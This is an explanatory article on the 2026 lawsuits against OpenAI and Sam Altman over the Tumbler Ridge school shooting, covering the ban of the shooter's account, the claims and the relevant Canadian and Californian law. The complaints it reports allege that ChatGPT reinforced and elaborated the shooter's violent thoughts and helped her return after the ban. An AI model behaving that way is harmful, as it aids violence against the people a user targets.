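# The thirty new lawsuits against OpenAI and Sam Altman over the Tumbler Ridge shooting

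## The shooting, the banned account and the lawsuits that came first

On 2 September 2026, survivors of a mass shooting that February at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, Canada, filed thirty lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The plaintiffs are students, teachers and a principal who were at the school during the attack. They sued in federal court in San Francisco, where victims' families had already brought seven suits in April. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack and had not told the police. The plaintiffs say the company could have prevented the shooting, and they accuse its executives of putting public image ahead of public safety, which OpenAI denies. The suits matter beyond the town because American courts have barely begun to decide what a chatbot's maker owes to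 strangers when its staff see signs of violence in a user's conversations.

Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the US broadcaster NPR had counted a little over thirty earlier suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms to or by chatbot users. The September filings nearly doubled that total in a day. They brought the number of suits by people from Tumbler Ridge to 37, not counting the suit that the government of British Columbia later filed against OpenAI and Altman.

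### The attack of 10 February 2026

Tumbler Ridge is a remote mining town of about 2,400 people in the northeast of the province. At about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time on 10 February, the local detachment of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) received a report of an active shooter at the secondary school. Officers arrived within two minutes and came under fire as they approached. Minutes after entering the school, they found the shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, dead of what appeared to be a self-inflicted injury.

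She had killed a 39-year-old woman and an 11-year-old boy at a house in the town, then six people at the school: five students aged 12 and 13, and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, a 39-year-old educational assistant. The RCMP (2026) published the names of all eight victims two days later. Reports of nine dead include the shooter.

Figures for the injured vary much more. On the evening of the attack, the RCMP wrote in *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026) that medical staff were assessing about 25 people for non-life-threatening injuries and that one victim had died on the way to hospital. By the next day, police had corrected both statements in *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026). The victim they had believed dead was alive, and was one of two people, aged 12 and 19, flown to hospital in serious condition. Staff at the local clinic had found "no discernible physical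 injuries" among the people taken there. On the police figures, two people survived with serious wounds, and the "two dozen injured" in many news stories seems to come from the first evening's count of people under assessment. The difference matters here because the September plaintiffs sued as people who were present, and most of what they describe is terror and grief.

Accounts also disagree about how the boy killed at the house was related to the shooter. Police named the two people killed there as Jennifer Jacobs and Emmett Jacobs, but on 11 February they declined to confirm any victim's relationship to the shooter. News organisations agree that Jennifer Jacobs was the shooter's mother. CFJC Today's *Here’s what we know about the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting investigation* calls Emmett the shooter's half-brother, while Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*,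 calls him a stepbrother, and other reports say only "brother". Half-brother appears to be the best-supported description.

On 11 February the RCMP believed that the shooter had acted alone. In October, however, a grand jury in Washington state indicted James Bryant, aged 30, for conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). An indictment means that the grand jury found probable cause to prosecute, but the charge remains unproven.

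### How the ban became public

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the shooter's first ChatGPT account after its automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The company did not tell the police. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack.

The public knew none of this on the day of the shooting. Police released the shooter's name on 11 February, and on 12 February OpenAI asked the provincial government for a contact at the RCMP, as Depner (2026) reported. On 20 February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the authorities months before the attack, but that the company had not done so. The same day, RCMP spokesman Staff Sergeant Kris Clark confirmed that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the shootings.

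Clark also objected to the newspaper's headline that OpenAI staff had "raised alarms" months earlier. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) quotes him calling it "somewhat misleading", because the company did not share its internal flag with anyone outside until after the killings. His correction is fair and important for the litigation. Nobody disputes that OpenAI had some warning signs in June 2025, but there is disagreement over how serious they looked at the time and who should have been told.

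OpenAI said the activity had not reached the level of risk it requires before reporting a user to the police. Canadian officials summoned the company's safety team and threatened regulation if nothing changed. OpenAI promised tighter safety measures and set up a direct line of contact with the police, Turki reported. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it looked as if the company could have prevented the shooting.

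Altman's apology came about a month after he promised one to Eby and to the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, Darryl Krakowka. The local paper, Tumbler RidgeLines, published his letter, dated 23 April 2026, in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*. Altman wrote that the three men had agreed a public apology was necessary, but that the community had also needed time to grieve. He said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not told the police about the account it banned in June, and that the company would work with all levels of government to help prevent anything similar. Eby called the letter necessary, "and yet grossly insufficient".

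The letter probably helps the plaintiffs less than its tone suggests. It confirms that OpenAI did not call the police, which the company had already acknowledged. Expressing regret for not calling does not concede that the law required a call or that a call would have stopped the attack. The plaintiffs still have to prove both.

### The suit in British Columbia

The first case began in Canada, before the apology. On 9 March 2026, the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was one of the two seriously wounded survivors, sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court. *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026) lists the plaintiffs as Maya, her mother Cia Edmonds and her sister.

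The family alleged that the shooter had fired at Maya three times at close range, hitting her in the head and neck, and that a catastrophic brain injury would leave her with permanent cognitive and physical disabilities. They also alleged that ChatGPT had served the shooter as a confidante and collaborator. The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) quotes the filing's claim that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan an attack with many victims. OpenAI has said that it considered going to the police about the account and decided against it, but it has not said that it knew of a plan.

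Seven weeks later, the family had effectively moved its case to California, where Maya Gebala became one of the plaintiffs. Her lawyers believed she could seek wider remedies there, without a Canadian-style cap on damages. It is unclear whether the family formally withdrew the British Columbia claim.

### The April suits

On 29 April 2026 the families filed seven overlapping suits against OpenAI and Altman in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. One was for Maya Gebala, and the other six were for the five children and the educational assistant killed at the school (Sagan, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI*). The suits therefore cover everyone who died at the school except the shooter, but not the two people killed at the house.

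Two law firms represent the plaintiffs: Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott of Vancouver, and Edelson PC, an American firm that has built a practice on suing AI companies. Edelson PC (2026) lists five kinds of claim. The account comes from a party to the case, on a web page that also invites new clients, but it is a usable guide to what the firm filed:

- negligence, meaning carelessness that breaches a legal duty and causes harm;
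- wrongful death, a claim that relatives bring when someone else's wrong has caused a death;
- aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to another person's wrongful act;
- product liability, the responsibility of a maker for harm from a defective product;
- breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, a statute against unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.

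The lawsuits allege both that OpenAI failed to warn the police and that its product was defective. On the first claim, the plaintiffs allege that a specialised safety team reviewed the first account in June 2025, judged the user a credible and specific threat to real people, and urged the company's leaders to notify the RCMP, but that the leaders overruled the team. On the second, the complaint for Maya Gebala, quoted in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in this account of events, "to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". A court could accept either claim and reject the other, for example by finding that OpenAI had no duty to call anyone but still sold a defective product.

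The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's leaders stayed silent because a report to the police would have exposed how many conversations about violence take place on ChatGPT. That might have endangered a public share offering that would value the company at nearly $1 trillion, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The plaintiffs also say the company knew that proper safety measures would reduce its market share. Outsiders can rarely prove what executives were thinking without internal documents. These allegations matter because California law reserves punitive damages, money awarded to punish a defendant beyond compensation, for conduct much worse than carelessness. In September the plaintiffs added an accusation about the influence of OpenAI's public relations staff.

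OpenAI responded to the April suits by calling the shooting a tragedy and pointing to its "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence. It said it had already strengthened its safeguards, including how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. In a blog post the night before the filing, it had restated its rule of notifying the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

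On the day of filing, Jay Edelson, the lead American lawyer, said that the plaintiffs would probably seek more than US$1 billion. The figure has been widely reported, including in CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit*, but it is his forecast, and no court has put a value on any of the claims. Edmonds rejected Altman's letter the same day, calling it empty and soulless, and asked whether he had used ChatGPT to write it.

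Outside lawyers disagreed about whether such suits are a good idea. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University School of Law told NPR that claims of negligence and defective design were "the new frontier of Internet law", but he questioned whether a lawsuit is the right way to regulate speech and noted that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, argued that without strong regulation, it falls to civil claims to restrain AI companies.

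### How a civil suit proceeds

In a civil suit, a private party or sometimes a government asks a court for money from another party or an order against it. The penalty for losing does not include prison. An American civil case begins with a complaint, a document in which the plaintiff says what happened, which laws the defendant broke and what the court should do about it.

A complaint contains only allegations. The lawyer who signs it certifies, roughly, that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. No judge has checked the claims in the Tumbler Ridge complaints, and no witness has been questioned about them. OpenAI agrees that it banned the first account and did not call the police, but it has not confirmed the plaintiffs' claim that safety staff urged a call and executives overruled them. Plaintiffs can also plead a point "on information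 and belief", which means they think it is true but do not know it first-hand. One of the September plaintiffs did this for the claim about who made the final decision.

The defendant can reply point by point or first file a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case before trial. For the main kind of motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give any remedy. Whether OpenAI wins or loses such a motion, the ruling does not establish whether the plaintiffs' version of events is true. A defendant can also argue at this point that the case belongs in another court. If the judge finds a gap in the complaint, the plaintiff is often allowed to rewrite it.

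Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported on 18 September that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions. By 19 November it was asking the judge to throw the suits out on free speech grounds, among others. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the company argued that the First Amendment of the US Constitution should protect conversations with AI as it protects books and video games.

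A case that survives moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other, put written questions to it and examine its witnesses under oath. Obtaining evidence this way is a large part of why these plaintiffs are suing. The September plaintiffs want the shooter's message history with ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to alert the authorities, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Handing a document to the other side does not make it public, and a party can ask the court to seal a filing to keep it out of the public record. In November, OpenAI asked the court to seal the chat records. It lost in early December, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reported.

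Once both sides have gathered their evidence, either can ask the judge to decide the case without a trial by arguing that no important fact is in real dispute. Otherwise the case goes to a jury. Jurors in a federal civil trial must normally be unanimous, but they need only find the plaintiff's case more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the "beyond reasonable doubt" used in criminal trials. For punitive damages, California raises the civil standard to clear and convincing evidence. The losing side can appeal.

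Most civil suits settle before a verdict. The parties can settle at any stage, and the defendant usually pays without admitting fault, often on confidential terms. By April 2026, settlement talks were already under way in an earlier case brought by the family of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Edelson PC works on contingency, so its clients pay nothing unless they win. A settlement could bring the Tumbler Ridge families money years before a verdict would, but it would leave open whether OpenAI had to call the police.

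## Who the thirty new plaintiffs are and what they claim

The April suits concerned six deaths and one catastrophic brain injury, losses that courts have established ways to value. The students, teachers and principal who sued in September mostly describe terror and seeing other people die, and American judges have long restricted who can claim money for that kind of harm.

The plaintiffs' lawyers announced these cases in April, when they said they would file more than two dozen further suits "in waves" over the next several weeks, according to Citizen Tribune's *OpenAI facing ‘waves’ of US lawsuits over Canada mass shooting*. It took them four months.

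One trade report, Miller's *OpenAI PR team overrode safety concerns before Canada mass shooting, suits allege* (2026), published late on the day of filing, gives the number of complaints as 20. MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026), a summary that the same legal news service posted about three and a half hours earlier, gives thirty. That figure is much better supported, since Bond, The New York Times (2026) and the plaintiffs' own lawyers also give it. Miller may have counted only the complaints that had reached the public docket by then, or 20 may be a mistake.

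### Accounts from the school

Deidre Rushlow was in her first official year as a teacher, teaching Grade 7 English and humanities at the school where she had been a pupil, a trainee and a substitute. On 10 February she had sent some of her students to the library with her educational assistant, Shannda Aviugana-Durand. In her complaint, which Global News quotes, Rushlow alleges that when the gunfire started she locked her classroom door and pulled the remaining students under her desk. The shooter found the door locked and fired through it. Rushlow phoned the library from under the desk to check on the others. Aviugana-Durand and several of those students died in the library.

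Rushlow (2026) wrote in *Statement of Deidre Rushlow* that the career she had loved now terrifies her, and asked how she could ever again be responsible for another parent's child. She also wrote that individuals at OpenAI "recognized the shooting was going to happen". Her claim goes further than the lawyers' allegation that safety staff judged the user a credible threat, and OpenAI has not acknowledged anything like it.

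Federal court rules require filings to identify children by their initials. "D.I.", who is 16, was in a science classroom when he heard shots and screams in the hallway. Bullets then came through the classroom door. His teacher told the students to hide under their desks, left the room, and came back carrying a gravely wounded younger student. The teacher moved everyone into a small storage closet that shared a wall with the library and gave the girl first aid. D.I. alleges that he watched her die there.

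The law firm released a similar account by an unnamed Grade 10 student. He said other students in the closet had armed themselves with kitchen knives and heavy tools in case the shooter came in, and that his teacher had performed CPR for 45 minutes. During the evacuation he had to step over a victim's body, CFJC Today reported. Another plaintiff, "A.C.", is 13 and was trapped in the library. The group also includes a teacher who was in the same classroom as her nephew, and siblings who lost contact and each feared the other was dead.

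No court has tested the plaintiffs' allegations. OpenAI has publicly disputed those about its own conduct, but not the plaintiffs' accounts of what happened to them in the school.

### Thirty-seven suits and no class action

Each September plaintiff has a separate complaint, and all 37 suits against OpenAI and Altman ask for a jury. The plaintiffs are not suing as a class, as American consumers often do. In a class action, one person or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds the whole group, including members who never speak to a lawyer.

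Federal rules allow a class action only if the group is too large for everyone to join one case as a named plaintiff. Judges often look for around forty people, so 37 is on the low side. A class seeking money must usually also show that its members' shared questions outweigh their individual ones. All 37 suits involve OpenAI's decision of June 2025, but the plaintiffs differ in what they saw, how close the shooter came and how badly they have suffered since, and those facts determine what each could recover. For this reason, the committee that wrote the modern federal rule in 1966 warned that class actions are ordinarily a poor fit for mass accidents.

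The thirty plaintiffs could have filed one joint complaint, because federal rules let people sue together over the same event. Filing separately keeps each plaintiff's story apart from the rest and gives each a claim to a separate verdict. "Our clients want a jury to hear what happened," Edelson said in CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors launch 30 new lawsuits against tech company OpenAI*. Separate suits also spread the risk, because one plaintiff's loss at trial does not bind the others. If one plaintiff wins, the others can sometimes prevent OpenAI from contesting the same point again, though judges have discretion over this and are less willing to allow it for people who could easily have joined the earlier case.

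One judge will hear the new cases separately, CP24 reported, but thirty-seven full trials are unlikely. Judges with many similar cases usually rule once on the shared legal questions and then try a few representative cases, which gives both sides an idea of what the rest are worth. Edelson says his clients are not seeking out-of-court settlements. Plaintiffs' lawyers often take that position at the start, and it doesn't prevent them from settling later. If the families do settle, a judge will have to review the terms for the children.

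### The five claims

Global News lists five claims against OpenAI and Altman. Negligence, aiding and abetting, and product liability carry over from April. The product claim is one of strict liability, so the plaintiffs would have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused harm but not that OpenAI was careless. The other two claims were not on the list that Edelson PC published for the April suits:

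- **Negligent entrustment:** OpenAI let someone use a dangerous thing when it knew, or should have known, that she was likely to hurt others with it. The textbook example is lending a car to a drunk driver.
- **Negligent infliction of emotional distress:** OpenAI's carelessness caused serious psychological injury.

Wrongful death is no longer among the claims, because these plaintiffs are alive and suing over their own injuries. California's Unfair Competition Law was on the April list of claims but is not on the Global News list, which may be incomplete.

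The New York Times led with OpenAI's failure to notify the police, while The Guardian (2026) wrote that the suits accuse ChatGPT of having "induced" the shooter to attack. The plaintiffs argue both, as they did in April, but the two arguments need different evidence. The first depends mostly on what OpenAI's staff knew and did in June 2025, and the second on what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter, possibly through both accounts.

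The main new allegation is that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police. OpenAI flatly denies this. Lehane is not a defendant. Claims Journal (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' assertion that "the risk of real-world deaths never factored into the calculation". Proving that would help the plaintiffs most with punitive damages, which require more than carelessness.

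### When a witness can sue in California

California's Supreme Court treats negligent infliction of emotional distress as ordinary negligence in which the harm is psychological, not as a separate legal wrong. A plaintiff therefore has to prove everything that any negligence claim requires, including that the defendant owed a duty of care. Judges added further limits because they feared that a single careless act could make a defendant liable to everyone who saw it or heard about it.

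The limits on bystanders' claims came from two cases about road accidents. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), a driver had killed a small girl while her mother and sister watched. The law then let a witness recover for shock only if she had been in physical danger herself. The sister might have had a claim because she had stood closer to the car, but the mother, a few yards further away, had none. The California Supreme Court found this indefensible and let the mother sue. It left later judges to decide case by case how far the new right went, and they disagreed.

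In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), the court replaced that case-by-case approach with fixed requirements. Maria Thing was nearby when a car struck her son, but she neither saw nor heard the collision. She ran to the road and found him bloody and unconscious. She sued and lost. To win such a claim in California since then, a bystander must be closely related to the victim, be present and aware of the injury as it happens, and suffer serious distress beyond what an unrelated witness would feel. The court added that, barring exceptional circumstances, "closely related" should cover only relatives living in the victim's household and the victim's parents, siblings, children and grandparents.

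That excludes many people who were close to a victim. In *Elden v. Sheldon* (1988), a man had watched his partner suffer fatal injuries in a car crash, and the court refused his claim because they were not married. A teacher's bond with her students, or a student's with a schoolmate, would not qualify either. Rushlow therefore cannot use the bystander rule for the deaths of Aviugana-Durand and the children in the library. D.I. cannot use it for the girl in the closet unless they were related, and nothing published suggests that they were.

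The plaintiffs with family in the building would also have trouble meeting the bystander rule. An aunt is on the court's list only if she and her nephew live together, and he would also have to have been hurt. Siblings are on the list, but the siblings among the plaintiffs both survived, though each feared the other had been killed. The rule compensates people for perceiving an injury to a relative as it happens, so mistakenly believing that a relative was injured probably does not qualify. Unless some of the thirty had a close relative whom the shooter hit, the rule may not help any of them.

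If any of them did, a more recent decision, *Downey v. City of Riverside* (2024), would help. Some lower courts had required bystanders to perceive the defendant's part in the harm as well as the harm itself, and nobody in the school on 10 February could have known that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account. In *Downey*, a mother heard her daughter's car crash over the phone and sued the city over the layout of the intersection. The California Supreme Court held that she did not need to have known at the time that the intersection was to blame. A relative's claim would therefore not fail because they learned of OpenAI's role from a newspaper ten days later.

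### The direct-victim route

The witnesses could instead argue that OpenAI wronged them directly. California lawyers call such plaintiffs direct victims, and the leading case is *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992). Julia Burgess's baby suffered brain damage during delivery while she was under anaesthetic, so she could not have met the requirement that a bystander be aware of the injury. The court held that she did not need to meet it, because her obstetrician owed a duty to her as well as to the child, and she could sue for breach of that duty.

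Under *Burgess*, such a duty can come from a relationship between the two parties, from something the defendant took on, or from the general law. Rushlow and D.I. had no relationship with OpenAI that bears on the shooting, and OpenAI never undertook to protect them, so they need a duty that the law imposes. The largest legal question in all 37 suits is whether the law gives an AI company any duty towards people whom a user may attack. If it does not, every plaintiff's negligence claim fails, whatever the injury.

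Even if the judge finds a duty, *Potter v. Firestone Tire and Rubber* (1993) limits claims for distress. The California Supreme Court said in that case that a defendant has no general duty to avoid causing distress, and that the breach must, with rare exceptions, have threatened the plaintiff with physical injury. Rushlow meets that condition about as well as an uninjured person can, because someone fired a gun through the door of the room she was in. Any duty to warn about a planned school shooting would exist to protect the people in the school from being shot, and Rushlow says she narrowly escaped.

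OpenAI would still have an argument, because California's appeal courts have disagreed about whether people who were in danger but not physically harmed can sue. In *Wooden v. Raveling* (1998), one court allowed a claim by a woman whom an out-of-control car had narrowly missed on her own property. The next year, in *Lawson v. Management Activities*, another court rejected claims by employees of a car dealership who had watched a plane fall and feared that it would hit them. The judges worried about making defendants liable for the momentary fright of everyone near an accident. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can answer that hiding from a gunman is nothing like a moment's fright and that only a limited number of people were in the school. That seems the better argument, but the federal judge would have to predict whether California's highest court would accept it.

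D.I. can make the same argument about the bullets that came through his classroom door. But the worst thing he describes happened afterwards, in the closet, to somebody else. The plaintiff in *Elden* was seriously injured in the crash that killed his partner, and he could sue for his own injuries but not for watching his partner die. On that reasoning, a jury could compensate D.I. for the fear of being shot but not for the death he witnessed. It is hard to see how anyone could separate the two in a 16-year-old's nightmares. OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to insist on trying, and his would have good reason to resist.

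The claim is weaker for plaintiffs who were farther from the gunfire. A student who hid in a far corner of the building and saw a body only on the way out was arguably in danger too, since the shooter was moving through the school and nobody knew where she would go next. But a judge who wants to limit who can recover may well exclude that student. The thirty plaintiffs could therefore get different rulings on the same legal question, which is another reason a class action would have suited them badly.

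The aiding and abetting claim would avoid most of this. Firing at an occupied classroom is an assault on the people inside, in the civil sense of deliberately making someone fear immediate violence. The victim can recover for fright alone, without any physical contact, and anyone who aids an assault is liable for the same harm. Aiding and abetting is therefore the claim under which a person who was under fire could most easily prove injury, though it sets a very demanding standard for what OpenAI must have known.

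### The Canadian rule

OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear these cases. Weichel quotes its argument that judges and jurors there are "best suited" to assess the issues of local law and public policy. The province's law on emotional distress might favor the plaintiffs.

The leading case, *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017), comes from British Columbia. A driver hit Mr Saadati's truck, but he could not prove any lasting physical injury from the collision. His friends and family testified that he had gone from funny and energetic to sullen and moody. The trial judge awarded him C$100,000 based on that testimony. The province's appeal court overturned the award because no expert had diagnosed a recognised psychiatric illness, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously restored it. A claimant has to show a serious and prolonged disturbance that goes beyond the ordinary upsets of life. A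 diagnosis can help prove this but is not required.

Canada's rule on proof of injury is similar to California's, where juries can also find serious distress without a named disorder. The courts differ more in how they decide who can sue. Canadian judges ask whether the defendant should have had the claimant in mind, and whether mental injury to a person of ordinary resilience was foreseeable. For witnesses, British Columbia's courts have considered how close the person was to the victim, and to the event in place and time, as the province's appeal court did in *Rhodes v. Canadian National Railway* (1990). They weigh closeness to the victim as one factor and have no fixed list of relatives. A boy who spent most of an hour in a closet with a dying schoolmate therefore has an arguable claim in British Columbia, while California's list of relatives excludes him at the outset.

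Saadati was in the collision himself, so his case did not settle what someone who was only a witness can claim. In an open letter to the town in March, the plaintiffs' Canadian lawyers wrote that a "significant body of case law" denies any duty to the loved ones of an injured person. They hoped at best that they "could possibly make new law". Tumbler RidgeLines' *Thirty more lawsuits against OpenAI* reprints part of the letter. It was about relatives who were not at the scene, but Canadian courts limit such claims for the same reason that Californian courts do.

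The firm puts British Columbia's cap on damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and the largest punitive award in Canadian history at C$1.5 million. An unrelated witness may therefore have a better chance of winning something in British Columbia but a much better chance of winning a large sum in California. Keeping the cases in San Francisco would not entirely settle which rule applies. A California court can apply another place's law to a particular issue if that place has the stronger interest in it, and OpenAI could argue that British Columbia has the stronger interest in an injury suffered in one of its classrooms.

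### What the plaintiffs want from the court

John Rice, the lead Canadian lawyer, listed getting the chat history and OpenAI's internal documents first among his clients' aims. The documents they want include any that show who recommended a report to the police and who decided against it. The plaintiffs could get these through discovery even if they later lose.

They also want compensation and what Rice calls "historic" punitive damages, meant to deter OpenAI and other technology companies. None of the September plaintiffs has publicly said how much they are seeking. Compensation could cover suffering, therapy and lost earnings, and the lost earnings could be substantial for a teacher who left the profession in her first year.

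The last demand is for an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change how it operates. Rice told Global News that this was probably the most important part for the families. He wants safety reforms, warnings and compulsory reports to the police. The law firm describes these as obligations on "major" platforms generally, but a court can give orders only to the parties before it and those acting with them, so rules for the whole industry would have to come from a legislature.

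Even an order against OpenAI alone would be difficult to get. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a man whom police officers had choked could sue for damages but could not get an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have to show that they themselves face a real threat of future harm from OpenAI's practices. Wanting to protect other towns is not enough in federal court. The Unfair Competition Law, which Californians often use to seek such orders, also requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property through the unfair practice.

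The effect of an order would also depend on its wording. Rice asked for reports of "all foreseeable and imminent acts of violence". OpenAI says it already notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk, so such an order might change little beyond letting a judge enforce that practice. CFJC Today's summary has "foreseeable" without "imminent", which would make the obligation far broader. It might also be too vague, because an injunction must tell the defendant in reasonable detail what to do. OpenAI could agree to new reporting rules in a settlement without any plaintiff having to prove a right to them, whereas a jury's verdict on damages could not impose such rules.

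## How OpenAI flagged the account and decided not to call the police

All 37 suits, and the provincial suit after them, stem from OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to call the police. The company has confirmed the outline of what happened, most fully in a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, sixteen days after the attack. Six days before the letter, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI staff had considered going to the police. The plaintiffs allege more than either the letter or the article, especially about who made the decision and why.

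### The automated flag

O'Leary confirmed that an automated system had detected the account and that OpenAI shut it down for breaking its usage policy. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 800 million users and handles over 2.5 billion queries a day, according to the American magazine Mother Jones, and flagged accounts make up a tiny fraction of that traffic. At that scale, software has to do the initial screening.

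The letter does not describe what set off the system. According to a summary carried by the Canadian radio station CKOM, the *Journal* reported that it was a series of posts about scenarios of gun violence. The plaintiffs use stronger words, saying that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" in the April suit for Maya Gebala (quoted by Bond) and for "gun violence activity and attack planning" in the September suits (quoted by Claims Journal).

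The word "planning" matters because OpenAI's defence is that it saw no credible and imminent plan. If the phrase is the name of a category in OpenAI's software, it shows only what kind of content the program was built to catch. If an employee wrote it after reading this user's conversations, it would be much more damaging.

It is also unclear how much of the account anyone read. O'Leary wrote that the company had judged the case on "what we could see at that time". Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Barbie with a body count’* that the amended complaints, made public on 8 December, quote conversations from spring 2025 in which the shooter wrote about a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI had those messages on its servers, but a reviewer may have seen only the passages the software picked out. A jury could find OpenAI careless in either case, though reading such messages and doing nothing is worse than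 failing to open them.

### The review and the argument about the police

The flagged account went to human reviewers. O'Leary wrote that they had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI therefore accepts that it considered a referral at the time.

Reports of a disagreement among staff come from the press. Mother Jones wrote that a group of employees debated whether to notify the police and that company leaders decided the case fell short of the referral threshold. Futurism described it as a debate among high-level staff. O'Leary mentioned no disagreement in her letter, but there very probably was one. When Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, attacked the September suits, he disputed who had taken part and their motives, and he called such cases "really difficult and complex situations".

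The number of employees who wanted to call the police is less certain. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that "some members" of the safety team urged it. The September plaintiffs allege a more formal recommendation. They say the Intelligence and Investigations team, which reviews flagged accounts for real-world threats, concluded that the user "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the RCMP. If only some members wanted a referral, their colleagues may have argued against it, and leaders who settled that disagreement would not have overruled the experts in the way the plaintiffs describe.

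### The referral threshold in June 2025

OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. A threat is credible if there is reason to think the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if the violence may come soon.

The closest thing to a published version of the policy is a summary that OpenAI posted in August 2025, two months after the ban, and that Mother Jones quotes at length. According to the summary, a small team trained on the usage policies reviewed cases of users planning to harm others and had the authority to ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". The word "may" left OpenAI some discretion even when a case met that threshold. The reviewers assessed the danger, but the summary did not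 state who then decided whether to contact the police, a point the plaintiffs and Kwon now dispute.

O'Leary later wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a means or a time. This suggests that reviewers in June 2025 were looking for all three, or close to it. Under such a test, a person could write at length about wanting to kill people and still not meet the threshold because they hadn't named a date.

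This may explain how both sides can describe the same review so differently. In the April suits, the plaintiffs allege that the safety team found the threat "credible and specific"; in September, they allege that it found the threat "credible." Neither word means imminent. The investigators could have believed that the user was dangerous while their superiors, applying the written rule, concluded that nothing showed an attack was near. In that case, the plaintiffs' best argument would be that the rule was unreasonable. It would be harder to argue that executives ignored a finding that the rule had been met.

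### Why OpenAI did not call

OpenAI has cited privacy as one reason for caution about referring users to the police. According to Mother Jones, it also told the *Journal* that involving the police unnecessarily can distress the people concerned and their families. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI feared exposure before a share offering and wanted to avoid the burden of future reports. According to the April complaints, quoted by Legal Newsline, warning the RCMP "would set a precedent" that obliged OpenAI to notify the authorities whenever its safety team identified a user planning violence, and the company would then have needed a dedicated referral team.

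The two explanations overlap because both are about the volume of referrals. People at the same meeting could have worried about sending the police to too many homes and about having to report too many users. Only records from the time could show which of these concerns influenced the decision.

Specialists who spoke to Mother Jones interpreted the decision differently. Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, pointed out that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police sometimes mishandle the reports they receive. An American threat assessment leader recognised a familiar failure, in which an organisation worries about a person but decides against reporting them after considering the consequences of a wrongful report. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by cutting ties with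 the user. None of them claimed to know what OpenAI's staff had said to one another. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told the magazine that, in his experience, the company's safety leaders took preventing harm very seriously.

### The ban and the second account

Nobody disputes that OpenAI closed the first account in June 2025. The ban enforced the company's rules but did little to protect anyone from the user, and it ended the conversations that staff knew to monitor.

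The shooter then opened a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but that it missed her and the company found the account only after police had released her name. OpenAI passed the account to the police. The date she opened the second account is not public, but Johnson describes an exchange from six months before the attack, which would mean she was using ChatGPT again by about August 2025, around the time OpenAI posted its policy summary.

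According to Legal Newsline, the April plaintiffs allege that she returned by following instructions from OpenAI and from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI lied when it later claimed she had "evaded" its safeguards. Futurism quotes their accusation that the company was "inviting them back onto the platform". OpenAI does not mention any such instructions in its letter to the minister.

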